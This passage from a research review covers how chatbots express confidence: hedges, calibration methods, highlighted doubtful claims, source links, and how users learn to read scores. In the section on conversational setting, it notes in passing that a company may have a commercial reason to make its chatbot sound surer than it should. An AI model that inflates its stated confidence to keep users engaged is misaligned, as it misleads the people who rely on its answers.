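2. If confidence is 65% or lower, the program asks for an explanation that begins "I am not sure". Between 65% and 75% it asks for "I am somewhat sure", and above 75% it asks for "I am sure".
3. The user sees the explanation but not the number.

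The researchers simulated the effect of this rule, and no participant used a system that followed it. The simulation used data from the second experiment, in which different people had seen different wordings for the same question. If the model's confidence was 60%, for example, the researchers kept the estimates of people who had seen "I am not sure" and dropped the rest.

In these matching trials, the readers' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69, up from about 0.60 with the default explanations. Their ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5, with smaller improvements for the other two models. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which inflates the results. But the average across all the thresholds tried for GPT-3.5 was still better than the default, with an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20.

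The prompts sometimes changed both the tone and the content of the explanations. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was not sure of a correct physics answer, it gave a poor reason and then named a different answer as correct. Some readers may have reacted to weak or contradictory arguments as well as to the hedge.

Participants who saw exam questions also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate in the matching trials. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but most of them didn't know enough about the subjects to correct them.

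### Training and prompting models to hedge accurately

A model is linguistically calibrated if answers that sound 70% certain to readers are right about 70% of the time. The easiest way to attempt this is to ask the model to hedge when it is unsure, but the model then chooses which phrases to use.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more guidance. One version of the method uses the agreement among repeated answers, such as how often the model answers "Tartu" when asked several times for the capital of Estonia.

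1. The program asks the question 20 times, and 14 of the answers are "Tartu", so the raw score is 70%.
2. It corrects the score with Platt's method, using graded questions. If answers with a raw score of 70% have been right only half the time, the corrected score is 50%.
3. It searches a list of hedges, each stored with the range of probabilities that readers take it to mean, and picks the five that fit best. One might be "it could be".
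4. A second model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases, perhaps as "It could be Tartu".

The list stores a range for each phrase because two hedges can have the same average meaning while readers disagree much more about one of them. The program looks for hedges that match both the average and the amount of disagreement.

In tests with five models and three question sets, this version reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% when the graded questions came from the same set as the test questions, and by at least 30% when they came from a different set. The full method also did better than just asking the model to hedge, and better than giving the second model the corrected score without a list of phrases.

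But in the tests, three small language models, rather than people, judged how confident each rewritten answer sounded, and the same three had supplied the meanings of the phrases on the list. The researchers checked these models' judgments against human ratings, but the tests mainly show that the method produces wording these models interpret as intended. An experiment on how people read the rewritten answers would be a much stronger test.

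A developer can also train the model to choose better wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method proposed by Eikema and others in 2025 that improved the calibration of models' hedges. Zhou and colleagues suggest changing the preference data instead, by adding more hedged responses or by teaching raters to notice their bias against responses that express uncertainty.

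All these methods depend on a good estimate of confidence. In the bat-and-ball example, all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, so a program that relied on their agreement would have chosen a confident phrase.

### "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear"

A hedge can attribute uncertainty to the chatbot or to the question. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of hedge in an experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including an internet search. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight questions correctly.

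In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the answer was the same.

| Group | People | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
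| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and were significantly more accurate than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

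People seemed to interpret first-person and impersonal hedges differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations for its uncertainty, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

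### Does hedging just make people accept fewer answers?

Hedges may simply make people more suspicious of every answer that contains one, right or wrong, much as display A did in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of this because they placed the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
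|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Within both hedged groups, people accepted fewer right answers when the AI hedged, as the objection predicts, but acceptance fell more for wrong answers. People couldn't have learned from the hedges which answers were wrong, so they probably found out by checking. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

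The benefit of hedging depends on how often the AI is wrong, and here it was wrong unusually often. At the rates in the table, adding first-person hedges to answers at random would help on average only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. If the AI were right 80% of the time, random first-person hedges would do slight harm and impersonal ones would do more.

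That calculation may understate the benefit of first-person hedges, since people who saw them were also better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results.

People still often relied too much on the AI when it hedged. They accepted 48% of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge, while people without AI reached the same wrong answers only 35% of the time.

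Hedges should be more useful when they depend on whether the answer is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared perfectly placed hedges, which appeared on every wrong turn and no right turn, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. With perfectly placed hedges, people's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of right turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change.

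The AI's own uncertainty was a less reliable guide. It led to hedges on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong turns, which was not significant, and from 87% to 49% on the right ones. If every turn counts equally, someone would accept about five fewer errors and about five fewer right answers, so the hedges would not improve overall accuracy. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign that the answer was right.

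Zhou and colleagues also found that an agent's misplaced confidence can make people respond less well to its later hedges. In a version of their trivia game with feedback after each decision, players made the best choice 97% of the time when the agent always hedged its wrong answers and sounded certain of its right ones. In another group, the agent sounded certain of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then used accurate wording for the remaining 30. In those later rounds, players made the best choice only 86% of the time and had become slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary users.

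The objection is therefore right about hedges that bear little relation to accuracy, especially if users can't check the answer.

### The same phrase in different conversations

Even a well-placed hedge doesn't always have the same effect. The published version of *REL-A.I.* draws on nine studies with 450 people, in which Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of trivia game to examine how the setting changes how much people rely on a phrase. An earlier version gives detailed results from three experiments with 50 people each.

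When Zhou and colleagues compared an agent that usually sounded certain with one that usually sounded unsure, players relied on the same moderately confident phrases 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the unsure one. The difference was larger for some phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". People seem to judge a phrase partly by how the speaker usually talks, so a developer who makes a chatbot hedge more often may also change how users read its other phrases.

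Players also liked the unsure agent less. Only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore have a reason to make it sound surer than it should.

How often players relied on a phrase also depended on the topic. They relied on moderately confident phrases 59% of the time for college mathematics questions and 50% for law. They relied on hedges 15% of the time for mathematics and 7% for law. The researchers suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model doesn't work like a calculator.

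The evidence on warmth is less clear. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's warmth by about a third, but reliance by less than 2% on average. The published abstract reports that politeness makes people rely on a model 30% more. In the earlier version, however, 30% is the difference in reliance between players who differed in how competent they found the agent, not the average effect of adding a greeting. Players who relied more on the agent may already have thought better of it.

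### Hedges in other languages

Language also affects how people read a hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* compared English with French, German and Japanese. For each of the other three languages, 45 bilingual people played a trivia game in both that language and English, so differences between the two could not come from having different participants.

When a prompt asked GPT-4o to express confidence, its wording reflected how speakers of each language tend to talk. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more in conversation, 59% of its phrases were hedges, while in English 96% expressed moderate or strong confidence. People were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because a hedge is less informative in a language where people use one routinely. The extra hedging may therefore not protect Japanese users from overreliance.

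They also relied more on confident phrases in Japanese. The last row of the table gives the overreliance risk described earlier, which is the product of the first two rows.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk per confident answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

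These estimates combine people's behaviour on trivia questions with the model's errors on exam questions, so they are rough. They also leave out wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge, and such cases may be more common in Japanese.

A designer who translates a list of hedges such as Yeh and colleagues' into another language therefore can't assume that the probabilities stored with them still apply. Speakers of that language would have to rate the translated phrases, preferably in answers from the chatbot they will use.

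## Marking doubtful passages and giving sources in long answers

A single confidence score becomes less useful as a chatbot's answer makes more claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, as with the agent's ten steps described earlier. A reader who sees "60%" learns that the answer may well contain a mistake, but not where to look for it.

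Readers may also need to respond differently to two answers with the same score. An answer with nine claims at 99% and one at 66% has the same 60% chance of being completely right. The table uses the penalties from earlier examples, 100 for each wrong claim accepted and 10 for each check.

| | Ten claims at 95% | Nine claims at 99%, one at 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting everything | 50 | 43 |
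| Cost of checking everything | 100 | 100 |
| Best policy | Check nothing | Check only the doubtful claim |
| Cost of the best policy | 50 | 19 |

To follow the best policy for the second answer, the reader needs to know which claim is doubtful.

### How errors reach the reader

Marking doubtful claims in an answer takes four steps, and each can go wrong. The program has to split the answer into claims, score each one and decide which to mark. The interface should then give the reader a way to act on the marks.

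Splitting an answer into separate claims is hard when the text is ambiguous. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "her car" without making clear whose car it is. People and language models can extract different facts from such a text. If the program picks the wrong owner, it will score a claim that the answer never made.

Splitting can also hide an error in how the pieces fit together. Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, used an answer that swapped the years of two films starring Beyoncé, dating *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002 and *Austin Powers in Goldmember* to 2003. Both films and both years appear in the Wikipedia passage that accompanied the answer, so a program that looked up each name and date separately would find nothing wrong.

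The methods described earlier for scoring answers can also score claims, but most claims in a good answer are right, so even a fairly accurate program will produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and the program marks 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. It marks seven errors and nine correct claims. If checking a claim counts as a loss of 10 and accepting a wrong one as a loss of 100, a reader who checks the 16 marked claims and accepts the rest has a total loss of 460, compared with 1,000 for checking or accepting everything. The marks are therefore useful even though most are false alarms. But three errors remain in the unmarked text, and a reader who thinks the program has verified that text will be surer of them than before.

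### Which words deserve a highlight

The easiest score to display is the probability of each token, but it may draw attention to the wrong words. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a score based on what programmers needed to fix. In the experiment, 30 programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI: one without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

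To find the likely edits, the researchers first had six other programmers correct the same code for each task, then highlighted any token that at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 characters for token probability and 203 for likely edits.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
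| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Changes to the same tokens when not highlighted | – | 23% | 47% |

When likely edits were highlighted, programmers were significantly faster than when improbable tokens were highlighted, and they added significantly less code than when nothing was highlighted. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit on any measure.

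Token probability did badly partly because, as noted earlier, it can be low just because the model had several good options, such as different names for a new variable. Other highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return". One programmer called the highlights noise and ignored them.

The comparison shows how much good highlights could help, not what a product could achieve today. The edit scores came from people who had already solved the same three tasks, whereas a working tool would have to predict edits to new code. Even these highlights could mislead. In one task, the only highlighted character was an extra zero. Deleting it made the code pass every test supplied, but the code still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted code with this mistake, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it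 sooner. Participants also complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

### What highlights do to reliance

People tend to like highlights in prose. Do and colleagues showed the Beyoncé answer, about half of which was wrong, to 104 employees of a technology company. Some designs coloured every part of the answer from red to green according to how well it matched the source, some highlighted only the parts with low scores, and others printed the scores as numbers. Each design had one version that scored words and another that scored phrases. People most liked the version that coloured every phrase. They said it made the answer easier to check, and they trusted the system more than when they saw plain text.

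More trust is a doubtful benefit when half the answer is wrong. All participants also saw the plain version first, and none had to find the errors, so the study is better evidence of what people prefer than of what helps them.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* describes an experiment that did measure reliance, in which 400 people answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the advice with improbable tokens in red or pink. Another saw plain advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it. For the law questions, the table shows how often people switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer.

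| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with highlights | 52% | 38% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |

Highlights significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although that change was not significant on the law questions. In the jar task, highlights significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice, from 47% to 30%. If we take the law figures at face value and treat both mistakes as equally bad, highlights help only when less than about 56% of the disputed advice is right.

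The reminder gave a better balance on the law questions, but not in the jar task. It was the same for every answer, so it can't have shown people which advice was wrong, but it may have prompted them to reread the argument. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that people may learn to ignore such a reminder if they see it every day. The highlights used token probability, the score that hadn't helped the programmers, so highlights based on a better score might not have discouraged people as much from using good advice.

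A highlight can also mark support instead of doubt. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models highlight the parts of an answer that drew on facts in the question. With these highlights, people working under a time limit recognised right answers faster and more accurately. But a model can quote every fact correctly and still reason badly from them, and when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right.

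### Ranking the claims to check

U-Lens (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a research interface that adds a ranking and suggested next steps to highlights of doubtful passages. The researchers first asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long answers. The participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and conflicts between sentences. One noticed that a text said something was first detected in 1968 after saying that people had observed it in 1054.

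The interface has three parts:

- **Highlights in the answer** mark doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations between claims.
- **A ranked list** puts the most doubtful items first and lets the user hide those below a chosen level.
- **A card for each item** explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the matter open.

The ranking of words, sentences and passages comes from a formula that estimates whether evidence supports the text, using signals the model produces while writing. The researchers fitted the formula to items from long answers that a second model had checked with web searches. The ranking of possible conflicts between claims uses a language model's confidence that each conflict deserves attention.

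In the test, 18 people imagined they were preparing an answer for a teammate and could check only five things. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that used the same scoring formula to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on text with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
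| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were significant except the one in correct verdicts. U-Lens mainly helped people choose what to check, and less clearly helped them reach the right conclusion. Nearly everything they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who judged every item to be wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. People who looked at the evidence were right less than three quarters of the time. They chose the main recommended step in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following the interface's suggestions.

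People who check the highlighted parts may also neglect the rest. Six of the 18 participants worried about losing their overall grasp of the answer or missing unmarked problems. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The results show how well people used their five checks, but not how many errors they left in the unmarked text.

U-Lens differed from the sentence labels in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking, the smaller highlights or the explanations caused the difference in results. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers excluded nearly flawless answers. With a more accurate model, more of the claims readers check would probably be correct.

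### Do sources work better than scores?

A source lets readers judge a claim without relying on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But it helps them find errors only if they read it.

In their 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. People could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates, assuming these would stay the same if Theta became more accurate.

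| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | Final accuracy if Theta is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 51% | 68% |

Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more of both. Sources alone did best when the system was 50% accurate, and sources with explanations did best when it was 80% accurate. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

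Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer 63% of the time. They reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them, and they spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to open links, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

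Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search tools often made statements their sources did not support. In such cases, an unopened link would give false reassurance. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, also found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

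Making sources easier to read might help more than adding links. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* suggested showing the relevant excerpt beside the answer, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for it. Confidence scores could then help readers decide which excerpts to read first. In an answer with ten claims and ten sources, a reader with time for two checks could check the two claims with the lowest scores.

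An explanation can also contradict the answer it is meant to support, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. A program could look for contradictions and highlight both passages, so that readers could check them without leaving the page.

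### When to ask the user a question

A model's uncertainty sometimes comes from an ambiguous question. Suppose an employee asks a payroll assistant, "How much holiday do I get?" The assistant has the rules for full-time and part-time staff, but no information about which kind of employee is asking. If 60% of the people who ask are full-time and it gives everyone the full-time figure, a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated. With the usual values, the average loss is 40 for accepting the answer and 10 for looking it up. If the loss from replying to "Are you full-time?" is only 1, the assistant should ask. The employee can supply the missing information, but a confidence score doesn't prompt them to do so.

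*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* uses a puzzle to study this kind of doubt. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, while the AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley found that models rarely asked which piece the person meant. When the models received the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

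Telling a model to ask whenever it is unsure would solve only part of the problem. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and their stated uncertainty rose too. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a lookalike with nearly as much confidence as they had given the right piece, so they would have had little reason to ask.

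A model can also reveal a misunderstanding by describing what it did. In the part of the study where 210 people judged recorded moves, those who saw only the AI's original messages said they would accept 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, the figures were 79% and 57%. Nobody in the study received a clarifying question in place of a score, so the study doesn't directly show which works better.

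The payroll assistant could use the same approach by writing "As a full-time employee, you get 25 days." A part-time employee could then notice the mistake. This may be enough when nearly everyone who asks is full-time. If 99.5% of them are, the average loss from accepting the answer is 0.5, less than the loss from replying to a question.

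## Correcting misreading through feedback, practice or adjusted scores

When people misread a confidence score, they can learn to read it better, or a designer can change the score to compensate for the misreading. Learning requires evidence about which answers were right, which many chatbot users rarely get. Readers don't have to learn anything if the designer changes the score, but the displayed number is then no longer the chance that the answer is right.

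### Learning what a score is worth

In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers tested whether 200 people could learn to interpret an AI's misleading confidence scores. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the scores related to the AI's accuracy.

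The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four relationships between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in all four. The typical scores in the table are medians calculated from the researchers' settings.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
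|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI came to reject most of its wrong answers while accepting most of its right ones. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

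Reversed scores were harder to learn. Among people who saw them, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, those who failed were mostly ignoring the score, whereas the successful learners treated high confidence as a bad sign.

### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model based on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

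ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and a higher value raises the person's estimate at every score. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value, and someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores.

After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *g* − *v*, is the prediction error. Both quantities then change in proportion to it, at a learning rate α:

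new *b* = *b* + α(*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α(*g* − *v*) ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The researchers estimated that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. A stated 90% has log-odds of about 2.20, so someone with these values gets 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 ≈ 2.12, a probability of 89%. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18, chosen for illustration, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34.

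| Stated confidence | Person's estimate before the error | Person's estimate after one error at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% |
| 10% | 29% | 43% |

If the AI had been right, the estimate at 90% would have risen by only about one percentage point, because the person expected a right answer. In the last row, an error at 90% makes an answer marked 10% seem more believable, because the person now thinks the scores are less informative in general. The person needs more trials to tell whether the AI is overconfident or its scores are uninformative.

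The full model has separate learning rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers. These rates varied widely between people. In the reversed group, the average learning rate for sensitivity after an AI error was 0.50 among successful learners and 0.015 among those who didn't learn.

### Why chatbot users may learn less

The overconfident AI in this experiment was much easier to learn about than an overconfident chatbot would be. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99, calculated from the researchers' settings). Most of its wrong answers had scores between 27% and 73%, so people only had to learn to accept answers above about 75%. If a chatbot gives 95% to nearly all its answers, right or wrong, users can learn from experience how often it is right overall, but not which answers to check.

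Participants also received 50 pieces of feedback in about nine minutes. A chatbot user who finds out whether an answer was right for only one in every ten answers would need 500 answers to get as much feedback. The answers they get feedback on may also be a biased sample. A user who checks only answers with low scores will never discover that the high scores are too high.

Li and Steyvers's experiment used only one kind of question, and the relationship between confidence and accuracy stayed the same throughout. Because a chatbot's calibration can vary by topic, its users would have to learn to interpret its confidence separately for each topic. A designer could let new users practice on a few dozen graded answers from the topics they will ask about. The experiment lasted only a single session, so we don't know how long such practice would help or whether it would carry over to other topics.

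### What confident errors do to later trust

People may also be slow to trust a model again after its scores improve. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). In each of 60 rounds, players saw a made-up question with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result.

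For one group, the model's confidence was a good guide in every round. A second group had ten such rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more good rounds. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. After the five errors, the second group earned about 4.0 cents a round, compared with 5.2 for the first. Five right answers with low confidence also reduced earnings, but slightly less, to 4.2 cents a round.

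A second experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Correct judgments up to round 40 | Correct judgments after round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Total earned from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

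Players who saw five confident errors eventually judged the answers almost as well as players who saw none, but they still bet less. A correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who thought their judgment was more likely right than wrong would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. The lower earnings of players who saw errors therefore reflect caution as well as misreading. That caution was understandable, because nobody had told them the confident errors were over.

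Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and 0.53 cents on questions in the other.

These results fit with those of Li and Steyvers if people can correct for a consistent bias more easily than for a change they don't know about. No experiment described here compares the two directly. It would still be sensible for a designer who recalibrates a model to tell users that the scores have changed.

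The scores in both experiments were unusually informative. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' good rounds, every answer with confidence above 55% was right. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts until the next day.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

A person can read the model's score correctly and still use it badly. Like the plant operators described earlier, people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's self-confidence in a series of experiments where participants predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year.

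In one experiment, 241 people made predictions without AI. Some had to give reasons why their prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence, and others had to decide how much to bet on their prediction. A third group first practised on 20 cases, learning the right answer to each and seeing how their confidence compared with their accuracy. All three methods made people more accurate than a control group. Giving reasons and practising with feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People in the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than those who gave reasons or practised, so users who most need such help may not realise it.

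In the next experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence, and about half of them had the feedback session first. The feedback group rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy was higher than the other group's, but so was their accuracy before they saw the AI's advice. They were already right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The feedback session also gave them 20 extra practice cases with answers, so some of the benefit may have come from getting better at the task itself.

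After the feedback session, people more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

A calibrated AI can still be unsure when it is right or confident when it is wrong. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an AI got six of ten answers right when its confidence averaged 60%, and nine of ten when it averaged 90%. Its scores were calibrated, yet it did one or the other on seven of the 20 answers. Poorly calibrated scores could have produced many more such answers, so Ma and colleagues advise designers to calibrate the AI before trying to calibrate its users.

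### Making people think before they accept advice

People may also misjudge advice because they barely think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of cases.

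The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. One of these also showed the AI's confidence score when it was low, but this made no significant difference.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
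| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but did not significantly reduce it for the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement. It also did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people's share of correct choices fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. It treats forcing as changing how much effort a decision takes, which would explain why people accepted less of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

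The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call a high need for cognition. Among them, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the people who benefited most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

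Newer experiments with generative AI have not produced clearer benefits. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who identified assumptions missed significantly fewer of the AI's errors than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither. Their feedback was the most accurate of any group's in the raw data, but after adjusting for the tasks and for differences between people, Ghosh and colleagues report that it was significantly less accurate than feedback from people who did neither. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that these exercises helped.

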